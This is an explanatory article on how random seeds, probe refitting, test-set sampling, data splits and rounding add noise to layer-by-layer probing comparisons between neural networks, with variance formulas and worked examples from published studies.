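# Seed noise in probing experiments: when a small gap between two models at a layer is real

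## What a layer-by-layer comparison measures and what a random seed changes

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and passes a new list to the next layer. These lists are the network's activations. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property of the input from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a review is favourable. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property in a form that a simple classifier can use.

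A researcher can probe every layer of two networks to find where one encodes more of a given property than the other. The conclusion sometimes depends on a difference of a point or less in probe score. But retraining one of the networks with only the random seed changed also shifts its scores, so a small difference between the two networks may be due to chance.

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) by Alain and Bengio, who fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) applied the method to ELMo-style language models. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) and *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP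 Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) then applied it to BERT, Google's language model.

### From activations to a layer curve

The smaller of the two standard BERT models has 12 layers, and at each layer it represents every word, or fragment of a rarer word, as a vector of 768 numbers. In Tenney and colleagues' numbering, layer 0 holds the vectors that the network looks up for each word before neighbouring words influence them.

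Building a probe starts with freezing the model. Its weights stay fixed from here on, so that training the probe cannot reshape the activations to suit the task. The researcher runs a set of labelled inputs through the frozen model and saves one vector per input from the layer under study. For a property of a single word, that word's vector will do; for a property of a whole sentence, a common choice is the average over all its words. On one part of these examples the researcher then fits a linear classifier, which Alain and Bengio write as

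softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the saved vector, *W* and *b* are the probe's own weights, and softmax converts the resulting numbers, one per possible label, into probabilities. Fitting adjusts *W* and *b* until the correct labels get high probability. The rest of the examples, which played no part in the fitting, supply the score, usually the percentage that the probe labels correctly. The researcher then moves to the next layer and starts again with a fresh probe. Plotting the scores against the layers gives the *layer curve*.

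Published pipelines differ. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) averages the vectors of each text, trains one linear classifier per layer for 50 passes over the data and reports test accuracy at each layer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) first rescales every activation to a common mean and spread. The spread of the raw activations differed considerably between layers, which can make the probe harder to fit at some layers and so distort the curve.

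Tenney and colleagues point out that a probe can miss information that is present, and that a probe's success does not show whether or how the network uses the information. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, object to accuracy, which is still the usual score, because it can be similar for very different activations. They prefer to count the bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

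The *gap* is the difference between two models' probe scores at the same layer. In *Emergent World Representations*, for example, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of an 8-layer network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. One copy learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, the other from a much smaller collection of championship games. A probe with one hidden layer then predicted from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The table gives the percentage of squares the probe got wrong.

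| Layer | Random legal games | Championship games | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

The gap at layer 7 is large enough that few readers would want a statistical test for it. The gap at layer 1 is less than a sixth as large and does need one. Differences can be smaller still in work on natural language. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* compared three architectures on labelling parts of speech, and all of the accuracies fell between 97.2 and 97.4 percent. Liu and colleagues found 97.26 percent for one version of ELMo and 97.31 for another, each at its best layer, and sensibly called the two models "essentially even" across their tasks.

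### What a training seed fixes

Two models can differ because of their recipes or because of random choices in training. A *recipe* is everything about training except those random choices: the architecture, the data, the objective and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step). A *run* is one complete training with a recipe, and a *checkpoint* is the saved weights of one run at one moment. Researchers always probe a checkpoint, but they usually want to draw conclusions about a recipe. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) started from this distinction in *The MultiBERTs*. Many published findings about BERT came from a single released checkpoint, and it was unclear which of them would hold in a second run. The team therefore trained BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data.

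In most training runs, the main random choices are the network's initial weights and the order of the data, which is shuffled and processed in small batches. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. All these choices come from a random number generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number, called the *training seed*.

Papers differ in what the training seed controls. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and each seed set both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Their software shuffles documents before cutting them into training sequences, so even the sequences differ between runs. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and dropout but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data,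 so all three runs in each group went through the batches in the same order. The paper's appendix discloses this and treats the reported spread as a lower bound. Fixing the data order can also be deliberate. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) does so in several experiments and describes it as common practice.

Fixing the seed also may not make a training run exactly repeatable. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) warns that repeating a run with the same seeds reproduces the data and its split exactly, but not necessarily every trained weight.

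### Why two runs end with different weights

Even a rounding error in the last decimal place can matter. Training takes many small steps, and each one depends on the weights from the previous step, so an early difference can grow.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how small an initial difference can lead two copies of a model to separate solutions. They trained an image classifier up to a chosen moment, copied it, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies to the end on identical batches in identical order. They then blended the final weights of the two copies in varying proportions and checked how far the error rose. A large rise means that the copies have settled on separate solutions. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to cause a large rise. Half a percent of the way into training, the same changes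 had much less effect.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models with new initial weights and a new data order each time, five with only new initial weights, and five with only a new data order. The standard deviation of the final loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 respectively. If the two sources of randomness acted independently and their effects added up, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five models per group give only rough estimates, but the results fit the idea that either change alone triggers most of the divergence. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also finds that initial weights and data order have about equal influence on how models handle inputs unlike their training data. Changing a seed that doesn't affect the data order, as in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, may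 therefore still produce much of the variation between runs.

Models with different weights can still get the same probe scores. Alain and Bengio note that two separately trained instances of a model may give their neurons entirely different roles, which makes it hopeless to compare activations number by number. Probing avoids this problem by fitting a new probe to each model. If the second run merely had the first run's neurons in a different order, a linear probe could reorder its own weights to match and score the same. Kwok and colleagues found that their copies apparently differed in more than neuron order, since the rise in error remained after they had matched the neurons as well as they could. The activations near the output had also drifted apart. But van der Wal and colleagues report that their language models' activations carry linguistic information in much the same way from seed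 to seed, and that training is largely stable, apart from two troubled runs at the largest size. The effect of a new training seed on a probe score therefore has to be measured, since it can't be inferred from how far the weights diverge.

### What a probe seed fixes

Training the probe also involves random choices. The *probe seed* determines the probe's initial weights, the order of the training examples and, in some studies, how the examples are split into training and test sets. In *RAPTOR* (2026), for example, each layer curve uses five seeds, which determine the split.

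The initial weights of a linear probe should matter little. Alain and Bengio observe that fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a worse local solution. But many researchers stop after a fixed number of passes, before the probe has quite reached the optimum, and probes with hidden layers lack this guarantee. A new split changes the score for any type of probe. Fixing the probe seed makes the score repeatable but no more typical. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) fixes the seed to make probe training deterministic, which does not show how much another seed would have changed its probes.

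The effect of changing the seed ranges from negligible to very large. Li and colleagues repeated their Othello probing 100 times with different seeds and got standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.10 points, so random variation in the probe does not explain the 1.5-point gap at layer 1. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), one checkpoint of the language model Gemma scored 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 under three probe seeds.

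Repeating the probe does not show how the scores would change if the model were trained again. Li and colleagues report no retraining of Othello-GPT in their appendix, so their standard deviations cannot show whether two training runs on championship games would also differ by 1.5 points. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) keeps the two seeds separate. For each recipe, it trains four image models with four training seeds and fits five probes to each, which gives 20 scores. It averages the five scores for each model and calculates the margin of error from the four averages. Treating the 20 scores as independent results would have made the margin narrower than four training runs can justify.

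### Noise scale, and a gap of half a point

The *noise scale* of a score is how much the score typically changes when only random choices change, usually given as a standard deviation. It can differ between training methods even on the same task. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) trained image models by three methods, with three training seeds each, and probed them with their weights frozen. In one probe setting, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for MAE, 0.6 for the paper's own method and 2.9 for I-JEPA.

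Noise scale here means only the spread of a score over random choices. It differs from the "gradient noise scale" in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), a statistic that predicts how many examples a training step can usefully process at once. It also doesn't refer to the random noise that some researchers deliberately add to activations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two 12-layer models come from two recipes, with one run each. At layer 3, the probe labels 81.3 percent of the test examples correctly for the first model and 81.8 percent for the second. Now suppose that somebody trains the first recipe several times with new seeds, and that pairs of these runs commonly differ by half a point at layer 3. The comparison would then often show a half-point gap even if the two recipes were equally good at that layer, so the gap is no evidence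 that the recipes differ or that the second one brings the property out earlier in the network.

If seed noise could plausibly produce a half-point gap between two models at layer 3, the gap doesn't show whether the models really differ, because a real advantage of that size would be just as hard to detect. But if runs of the same recipe with different seeds agreed at that layer to within a twentieth of a point, the gap would be ten times larger than any difference the training seed produces, and the seed would no longer be a plausible explanation. A proper test also has to account for the number of runs behind each score, but any test needs an estimate of the noise at the layer where the gap appears.

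## Stating the claim and listing the sources of noise

A half-point gap at layer 3 can support the claim that one checkpoint scores higher than another, or the claim that one recipe produces higher scores than another. A paper can switch from the first claim to the second within a sentence, but the two need different evidence because different random choices count as noise for each.

### Checkpoints and recipes

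If the claim is about two particular checkpoints, their weights are fixed, so noise comes only from fitting the probes and choosing the test examples. A checkpoint that scores higher at that layer because of a lucky start in training still scores higher, and someone choosing between the two may not care why. If the claim is about the training recipes, the next run might not have the same luck, so the researcher also has to average over training seeds.

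A similar question is whether the claim covers only the test examples used or all examples of their kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a driving test with published questions as a case where only one particular set of questions matters. A probing dataset usually represents all sentences or images of its kind, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. This question and the previous one have two answers each, so there are four possible claims.

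| Claim | Training seeds | Probe seeds | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A beats checkpoint B on this test set | as they are | average over | as they are |
| Checkpoint A beats checkpoint B on inputs of this kind | as they are | average over | average over |
| Recipe A beats recipe B on this test set | average over | average over | as they are |
| Recipe A beats recipe B on inputs of this kind | average over | average over | average over |

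It is easy to collect evidence for one row and write up another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports doing this. The project's conclusions had all taken the form "recipe A scored x, recipe B scored y, so B is worse", which holds only if training with recipe A twice would give x twice, and nobody had checked that it would. When the project varied the seed, the variation from training was about twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote. Some of the earlier results had been differences too small for the project's measurements to resolve.

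### Splitting a score into its parts

To see what each random choice contributes, write the score as a sum. Take run s of a recipe, fit probe number p to the activations at one layer, and test it on nₓ examples. Then

score = μ + aₛ + bₛₚ + c̄ + d̄ₛ

where c̄ and d̄ₛ are averages, over the test examples, of the effects cₓ and dₛₓ in the table. Each effect is zero on average. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, measures how widely it varies.

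| Symbol | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Recipe mean: the average score over all seeds and all inputs of this kind | none |
| aₛ | Training-seed effect: how far run s lies above or below the recipe mean | σₛ² |
| bₛₚ | Probe-seed effect: how far probe p lies above or below the average probe on run s | σₚ² |
| cₓ | Test-sample effect: how easy example x is for the recipe's runs in general | σₓ² |
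| dₛₓ | Interaction: how much easier or harder example x is for run s in particular | σₛₓ² |

The interaction is the least obvious of these. Two runs may label equally many words correctly in the long run and still disagree about "light" in "a light lunch". On a short test, a run that happens to get most of the borderline cases right will look better than it is. (Refitting the probe also tips some borderline cases, and bₛₚ includes that effect.)

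The training seed usually controls several sources of randomness, but it gets only one term because Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that each source had a similar effect on how much the resulting models differed. Other studies need an extra term, such as one for the point in training at which a model is scored. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares four variants of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features, using three seeds per variant and scoring every run at nine points during training. For two standard benchmark scores, the choice of variant accounted for only about a tenth of the variance, and most of the rest came from the seed and the point in training.

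Now average the score over nₛ runs, with nₚ probes fitted to each run and the same nₓ test examples throughout. Averaging n independent values divides their variance by n, so it remains to count the values. There are nₛ training-seed effects and nₛnₚ probe-seed effects. There are only nₓ test-sample effects, however many runs the researcher trains, because every run meets the same examples. The interaction has a separate value for each pairing of run and example, nₛnₓ in all. If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

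Var(mean score) = σₛ²/nₛ + σₚ²/(nₛnₚ) + σₓ²/nₓ + σₛₓ²/(nₛnₓ)

The number of probe fits, nₚ, appears in one term only. The number of runs appears in three.

This kind of accounting comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for exam scores and ratings. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies it to agents that search a small grid world for a red ball, where maps correspond to test examples and repeated plays to probe fits. Across its 60 training runs, the relative size of the noise sources depended heavily on the score used. About ten seeds per design were enough to detect a 10-point difference in the agents' final success rate. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would have required about a hundred, because 76 percent of the variance in that verdict came from randomness in the evaluation.

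### The variance of a gap

A gap is the difference between two such averages. If both recipes are tested on the same examples, an example that is equally hard for both lowers both scores and doesn't change the difference. This can remove a lot of noise. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. For a difference between two models to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, it must be about 11 points if the analysis treats their scores as unrelated, and about 8 if it compares them problem by problem.

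Assume that both recipes have equally noisy runs, equally many of them, and no seeds or starting checkpoints in common. Then

Var(gap) = 2 × [σₛ²/nₛ + σₚ²/(nₛnₚ) + σₛₓ²/(nₛnₓ)] + τ²/nₓ

The factor of 2 appears because each recipe has its own runs and probes. If one recipe is noisier than the other, the bracketed term must be computed separately for each and the two results added.

The new symbol, τ², represents the part of example difficulty that does not cancel. It is the variance, across examples, of the difference between the two recipes' average success. For instance, if every run of recipe A copes well with long sentences and every run of recipe B with questions, a test set that happens to contain many questions will favour B. The term drops out of a claim about this test set alone, since the advantage is real on those examples, but it stays in a claim about inputs in general. Knopov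 and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that training more runs does not shrink this term and that the spread between runs does not reflect it. A researcher can estimate it by resampling the test examples.

The textbook error bar for an accuracy *p* on nₓ examples, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/nₓ, is a poor substitute for these terms because it counts all differences in difficulty between examples as noise, including those that cancel. Knopov and Shvai studied 25 BERT runs fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews. In their data, 82 percent of the test sentences were classified correctly by all 25 runs, and the textbook variance was 3.6 times the variance observed between runs. Adding the textbook variance to the observed variance would have raised the number of runs their test required from 5 per recipe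 to 20.

### A hundred probes on one run

In this invented example, a researcher averages over the wrong source of noise. She compares two training recipes with one run each, and their probe scores at one layer differ by 0.5 points. Scores on this test set have a standard deviation of 0.4 points across training seeds and 0.1 points across probe seeds. The researcher knows only that probes vary, so she fits 100 of them to each checkpoint and averages their scores.

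Each average now has a standard deviation of 0.1/√100 = 0.01 points from the probe fits, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014 points. The gap is 35 times its standard deviation, and the error bars on a plot of the two layer curves would be too small to see.

That conclusion is sound for these two checkpoints on this test set, but badly wrong for the recipes. When comparing recipes, the standard deviation of the gap is √(2 × (0.4² + 0.1²/100)), or about 0.57 points, so the gap is only 0.9 standard deviations. If the effects follow a bell curve and the recipes are equally good, about 38% of such comparisons will show a gap at least this large in either direction.

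| Runs per recipe | Probe fits per run | Standard deviation of the gap | 0.5-point gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.57 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.26 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.13 | 3.8 |

More probe fits cannot replace more runs. The extra 99 fits per checkpoint reduced the standard deviation by about 0.02 points, and a million more would barely reduce it further. Five runs with one probe each more than halve the standard deviation, with a twentieth as many fits.

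Resampling only the test examples can create the same false confidence. In simulations, Knopov and Shvai built 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference between two training methods by resampling the test items while holding the runs fixed, a common practice when there is one run per method. When retraining moved the score by a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the intervals contained the true difference only about 53 percent of the time. Going from 2 runs per method to 12 did not help, because the intervals got narrower but still ignored the spread between runs. Knopov and Shvai note that these intervals are valid for comparing two fixed models.

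### How much of the spread between runs comes from the test set

The 0.4 points in the example have two possible causes. Some runs may encode the property better than others (σₛ²), or the runs may be equally good and differ on a handful of borderline examples (σₛₓ²/nₓ). Retraining a model and scoring it on the same test set shows only the sum of these two terms. The remedy depends on the cause. A test set sixteen times as large would cut the 0.4 to 0.1 if the interaction were the whole cause, but would leave it at 0.4 if the interaction played no part.

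Jordan (2024) separated the two for image classifiers in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, which first appeared as *Calibrated Chaos* (2023). Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks labelled 94.42 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst.

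Jordan then split the test images into two halves. If the lucky runs were better networks, they should have done well on both, but the top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. The same held for single images. In one pair, 36.2 percent of runs classified the first image correctly and 60.7 percent classified the second correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97 percent of runs would classify both correctly, and 21.83 percent did.

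If every image behaved like a separate coin with its own bias, the standard deviation of test accuracy would be 0.145 points, just short of the 0.149 observed. Jordan proves that the small excess yields an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy on the whole distribution from which the test images came. In the notation used here,

estimate of σₛ² = nₓ/(nₓ − 1) × [variance of the test score − (1/nₓ²) × Σ εₓ(1 − εₓ)]

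where εₓ is the share of runs that get example x wrong, and the sum runs over all test examples. The resulting standard deviation is 0.033 points, which means that only about a twentieth of the variance on the test set reflected real differences between the networks. A thousand networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, gave 0.118 points on the test set and 0.034 underneath.

Jordan traces the remaining variation to calibration. Among images that 30 to 40 percent of runs call a cat, roughly 30 to 40 percent are cats. For a task with two labels, a few lines of algebra turn this into a prediction. Let *q* be the share of runs that give an input the positive label. Calibration means that such inputs are in fact positive with probability *q*, so a run gets them wrong with probability *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*). The variance between runs on one such input is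 *q*(1 − *q*), exactly half of that. If the runs have nearly equal true accuracy, the variance of the test score is therefore about

error rate/(2nₓ)

Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-label tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

Runs don't always agree so closely. Networks trained for only 4 passes through the data differed in quality, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points on the test set and an underlying standard deviation of 0.52. Fine-tuning can also be unstable. Over 1,000 repetitions on a paraphrase task, the underlying standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller BERT and 2.08 for the larger one. The ImageNet networks were nearly identical on ordinary photographs but showed real differences on other kinds of images. Their underlying standard deviation was 0.257 points on sketches and about 0.18 on each of two other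 collections that differ from the training data.

The size of the test set therefore matters a great deal in probing. Suppose a two-label probe has an error rate of 20 percent on 500 test sentences. The calibration formula predicts that retraining the model would give scores with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, even if every run encoded the property equally well. The gap between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2 points, so a half-point gap could not be distinguished from noise. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard deviation of the gap would still be about 0.45 points.

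These figures are only a rough guide, because Jordan's networks learned the labels directly, while a probe reads a property that the model may never have had to predict. If a linear probe fails on the same hard sentences in every run, the scores will vary less than the formula predicts. But probing datasets often differ considerably from the text or images used in training, and Jordan's sketches suggest that the real differences between runs may then be larger. The estimate of σₛ² does not depend on calibration, and Jordan notes that its proof works for any measure of error. A researcher with several runs can therefore apply the estimate directly to probes if she has saved which test examples each probe got right.

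## Measuring the noise from the probe, the test set and the extraction of activations

A researcher can measure several sources of noise without retraining the model. She takes one checkpoint and varies only one factor at a time, so the spread of the scores comes from that factor.

| What she changes | What she holds fixed | What the spread of scores measures |
|---|---|---|
| The probe seed | Activations, training examples, test examples | Noise from fitting the probe |
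| The split into training and test examples | Activations, probe settings | Noise from the probe's training examples and the test examples together |
| The test examples, by resampling them | The fitted probe | Sampling error of the test set |
| The batch size or number format used to extract activations | Inputs, probe | Noise from rounding |

She then repeats these checks for the second model with the same seeds, splits and test examples. Changing the batch size or number format requires running the model again, but the other checks reuse saved activations and take little compute.

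### Refitting the probe with new seeds

Voita and Titov found that changing a probe's seed can reverse the ranking of two layers. They probed the released ELMo language model for parts of speech, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and repeated the fit with five seeds. With one seed, ELMo's layer 1 scored 97.48 percent and layer 2 scored 97.31. With another, layer 1 scored 97.38 and layer 2 scored 97.48. The model and the test sentences were the same both times, so a ranking based on a single probe per layer would have depended on the probe's seed. They compared two layers of one model, but the same noise affects a gap between two models at one layer.

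These layers could probably still have been ranked by accuracy. Voita and Titov also tried ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. Layer 1 scored higher with all ten, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the difference was smallest with the large default probe they used to test seeds. Averaging over more fits, or using a smaller probe, might have been enough to rank them.

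Seeds can matter much more when the test set is small. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, linear probes predict the understood subject of a verb. The understood subject of "leave" is John in "John promised Mary to leave" and Mary in "John told Mary to leave". The paper uses three probe seeds for each of seven language models. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, for two models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions.

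| Model | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.826 | 0.010 | 0.812 to 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.625 every time |
| Gemma-4 E4B, base | 0.569 | 0.064 | 0.479 to 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, instruct | 0.660 | 0.052 | 0.604 to 0.729 |

The standard deviations of all seven models lie between 0 and 0.064 when calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of seeds. Dividing by one less than the number of seeds, the usual correction for small samples, raises the largest value to 0.079.

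For Llama, the gap between the base and instruct versions is 0.20, far outside the spread over seeds. For Gemma, the gap is 0.09. With the corrected figures, the difference between one fit of each Gemma model would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the gap is within the noise. The best base score is also higher than the worst instruct score. The same noise affects one of the study's main comparisons, between what a probe can recover and how often the model itself answers correctly. The probe on the base Gemma model did better than the model's own answers by 0.042 with the first seed, but by only 0.007 when averaged over three seeds.

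The seed usually matters little for a linear probe, but each of these probes trained for exactly 100 passes on only 47 sentences, usually described by thousands of numbers each. With so many numbers and so few sentences, many different linear boundaries separate the training examples perfectly, and the initial weights influence which one the probe learns. *RAPTOR* explains that once the examples are separable, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss further, so there is no finite optimum. In its tests, a linear boundary separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. A penalty on large weights restores a finite optimum, and if the researcher then runs the fit to convergence, the same training examples give the same linear probe whatever the initial weights.

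Three seeds give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. If scores follow a bell curve, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. With 20 seeds, it runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate. Training a probe takes so little compute that there is rarely a good reason to stop at three seeds.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used 100 seeds. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each type of probe, they kept the seed with the lowest validation loss and compared its test loss with that of the seed with the median validation loss. The loss is a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Choosing the seed this way lowered the test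 loss by an average of 0.008 across types of probe, but the median reduction was 0.003. At their median seeds, the simplest linear probe had a loss of 0.064 and the best design had a loss of 0.025.

These figures measure what a researcher gains by choosing a seed, so they are not standard deviations. Some of the nonlinear designs varied so much between seeds that Kramár and colleagues plotted them separately. A researcher who keeps the best of 100 probes for one model but trains only one probe for another can also create a gap between the models, because the first gets an advantage unrelated to its activations. Kramár and colleagues gave every type of probe the same 100 attempts, then resampled the seeds to see how often one type would beat another. Their preferred design beat both linear baselines in every resample but tied with a design found by automated search, beating it 51 percent of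 the time.

Li and colleagues repeated their Othello-GPT experiment 100 times, but they seem to have varied only the probes and perhaps the data split. They write only that they ran "the same experiment" with different random seeds, but the standard deviations are about as small for an untrained network as for the two trained ones, which fits this reading.

If so, the repeats firmly establish that nonlinear probes do better than linear ones on the same network. At layer 7 of the network trained on random games, the error rate is 1.7 percent for nonlinear probes and 22.2 percent for linear ones. Li and colleagues also conclude that there are significant differences between networks "trained on different datasets". That is true of the networks they had, but the evidence for an effect of the datasets comes from only one network per dataset, however many probes they fitted.

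### The sampling error of the test set

Refitting a probe leaves the test examples unchanged, so it can't show how the score would differ on other sentences of the same kind. For a single score, the square root of the textbook variance gives a first estimate, known as the standard error. Voita and Titov tested their probes on 56,684 words, and with an accuracy of 97.4 percent the formula gives

√(0.974 × 0.026/56,684) ≈ 0.0007

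or about 0.07 points. Two unrelated scores of this kind would differ with a standard error of about 0.09 points.

When both scores come from the same words, what matters is *d*, the share of words that exactly one of the two probes labels correctly. If *g* is the difference between the scores, its standard error is

√((*d* − *g*²)/*n*)

Both ELMo probes get about 2.6 percent of the words wrong, so *d* can't be much above 5.2 percent, which would give a standard error of 0.10 points. If they make mostly the same mistakes and *d* is only 1 percent, the standard error is 0.04. The 0.17-point difference from the first seed is between roughly two and four standard errors. Someone who considered only sampling error might have taken it for a real difference, but the other seed reversed it.

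All these figures assume that each word is an independent draw, and words are not. The 56,684 words come from 2,416 sentences, about 23 to a sentence. A sentence with odd syntax can cause several errors at once, because the activations of all its words depend on the same context. Its errors then carry less information than the same number of errors scattered across the test set. If ρ is the correlation between errors on two words of the same sentence, and each sentence has *m* words, the variance grows by a factor of

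1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Even a correlation of 0.05 between errors in the same sentence would roughly double the variance and raise the standard error of a single score from 0.07 to 0.10 points. In the extreme case, where a probe gets either every word of a sentence right or every word wrong, the test set would be equivalent to only 2,416 independent examples and the standard error would be about 0.3 points. Errors can also be correlated across sentences, for example when the same ambiguous word recurs.

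The remedy is to resample whole sentences. The researcher draws 2,416 sentences at random from the test set, with replacement, and computes both models' scores on the words in this sample. She repeats this at least a thousand times and takes the standard deviation of the gap between the scores. This accounts for both the shared test words and the dependence within sentences, and no probe has to be refitted. If sentences from the same document tend to be alike, she should resample whole documents instead.

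*Encoded but Not Decoded* uses only 48 sentences, testing the probe on each one after training it on the other 47, so a single sentence changes the score by 2.1 percentage points. The standard binomial formula gives standard errors of 0.055 and 0.070 for the Llama scores of 0.826 and 0.625. If the two scores are treated as independent, they differ by about 2.3 standard errors of the difference, which is much weaker evidence of a real gap than the comparison with the spread over seeds suggested. The zero in the table means only that three probes each got 30 of 48 sentences right. It does not make the score precise, and the three probes may have failed on different sentences.

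The 48 sentences are also related, forming 16 groups of translations into English, Chinese and German. When the study resampled whole groups, the 95 percent intervals for individual results were 0.23 to 0.42 wide. Comparing the two Llama versions sentence by sentence might still show a clear difference, because the difficulty of each sentence affects both versions and would cancel. But with this test set, sampling error is a more serious concern for the Llama gap than the probe seed, even before accounting for the fact that the best layer was chosen using the same sentences.

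### New splits, and examples that belong together

Drawing a new split changes both the examples that train the probe and the examples that test it. The spread over splits therefore includes the sampling error of the test set, and adding that error separately would count it twice. *RAPTOR* used five splits, each with about 64 percent of the examples for training, 16 percent for choosing the settings and 20 percent for testing. On CounterFact, a collection of true and false factual statements, the score at the best layer had a standard deviation of 0.72 to 1.62 points across splits, depending on the language model. This version of the experiment kept all statements about the same subject together. On a similar test with statements about cities, where nearly every score was above 99 percent, the standard deviation was 0.28 to 0.85 points.

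A half-point gap between two models on CounterFact would be smaller than any of those standard deviations, but it could still be real if it were nearly the same size in every split. Checking this requires using the same splits for both models. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 underestimates the error of the average, because the five scores are not independent: the splits reuse one pool of examples, and any two training sets overlap heavily.

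A fault that all the splits share is a larger danger. *RAPTOR* first assigned statements to the training and test sets individually, so statements about the same subject could appear in both. With this split, its probe beat xRFM, a nonlinear method, by 1.94 points on CounterFact, averaged over six language models. When all statements about a subject had to stay on the same side of the split, the advantage fell to 0.01 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.59 to 0.61. More random splits of the original kind would have narrowed the error bar around the 1.94 points without revealing the problem.

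That comparison is between two kinds of probe, but a gap between two models could depend on the split in the same way if one model encodes the subject's identity more strongly. Li and colleagues split their Othello data at random, treating each pair of an activation and a square's state as a separate example. Positions from the same game, which often differ by only a few discs, could therefore fall on both sides of the split. Their small standard deviations do not show how the probes would score on new games.

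### Batch size and number format

The activations can also change slightly between extractions, even when the model's weights are fixed, because rounding depends on the number format and the batch size (the number of inputs that a graphics processor handles together).

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* measured the effect of batch size and number format on 768 probes for three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews as favourable or not, or text messages as spam or not. Each probe was trained on activations extracted in batches of 4 and in one number format, then tested repeatedly on the same texts, using activations extracted in batches of 4, 8 or 16 and in other formats. The formats were float32, which uses 32 bits per number, and float16 and bfloat16, which use 16. Bfloat16 has a wider range than float16 but rounds more coarsely.

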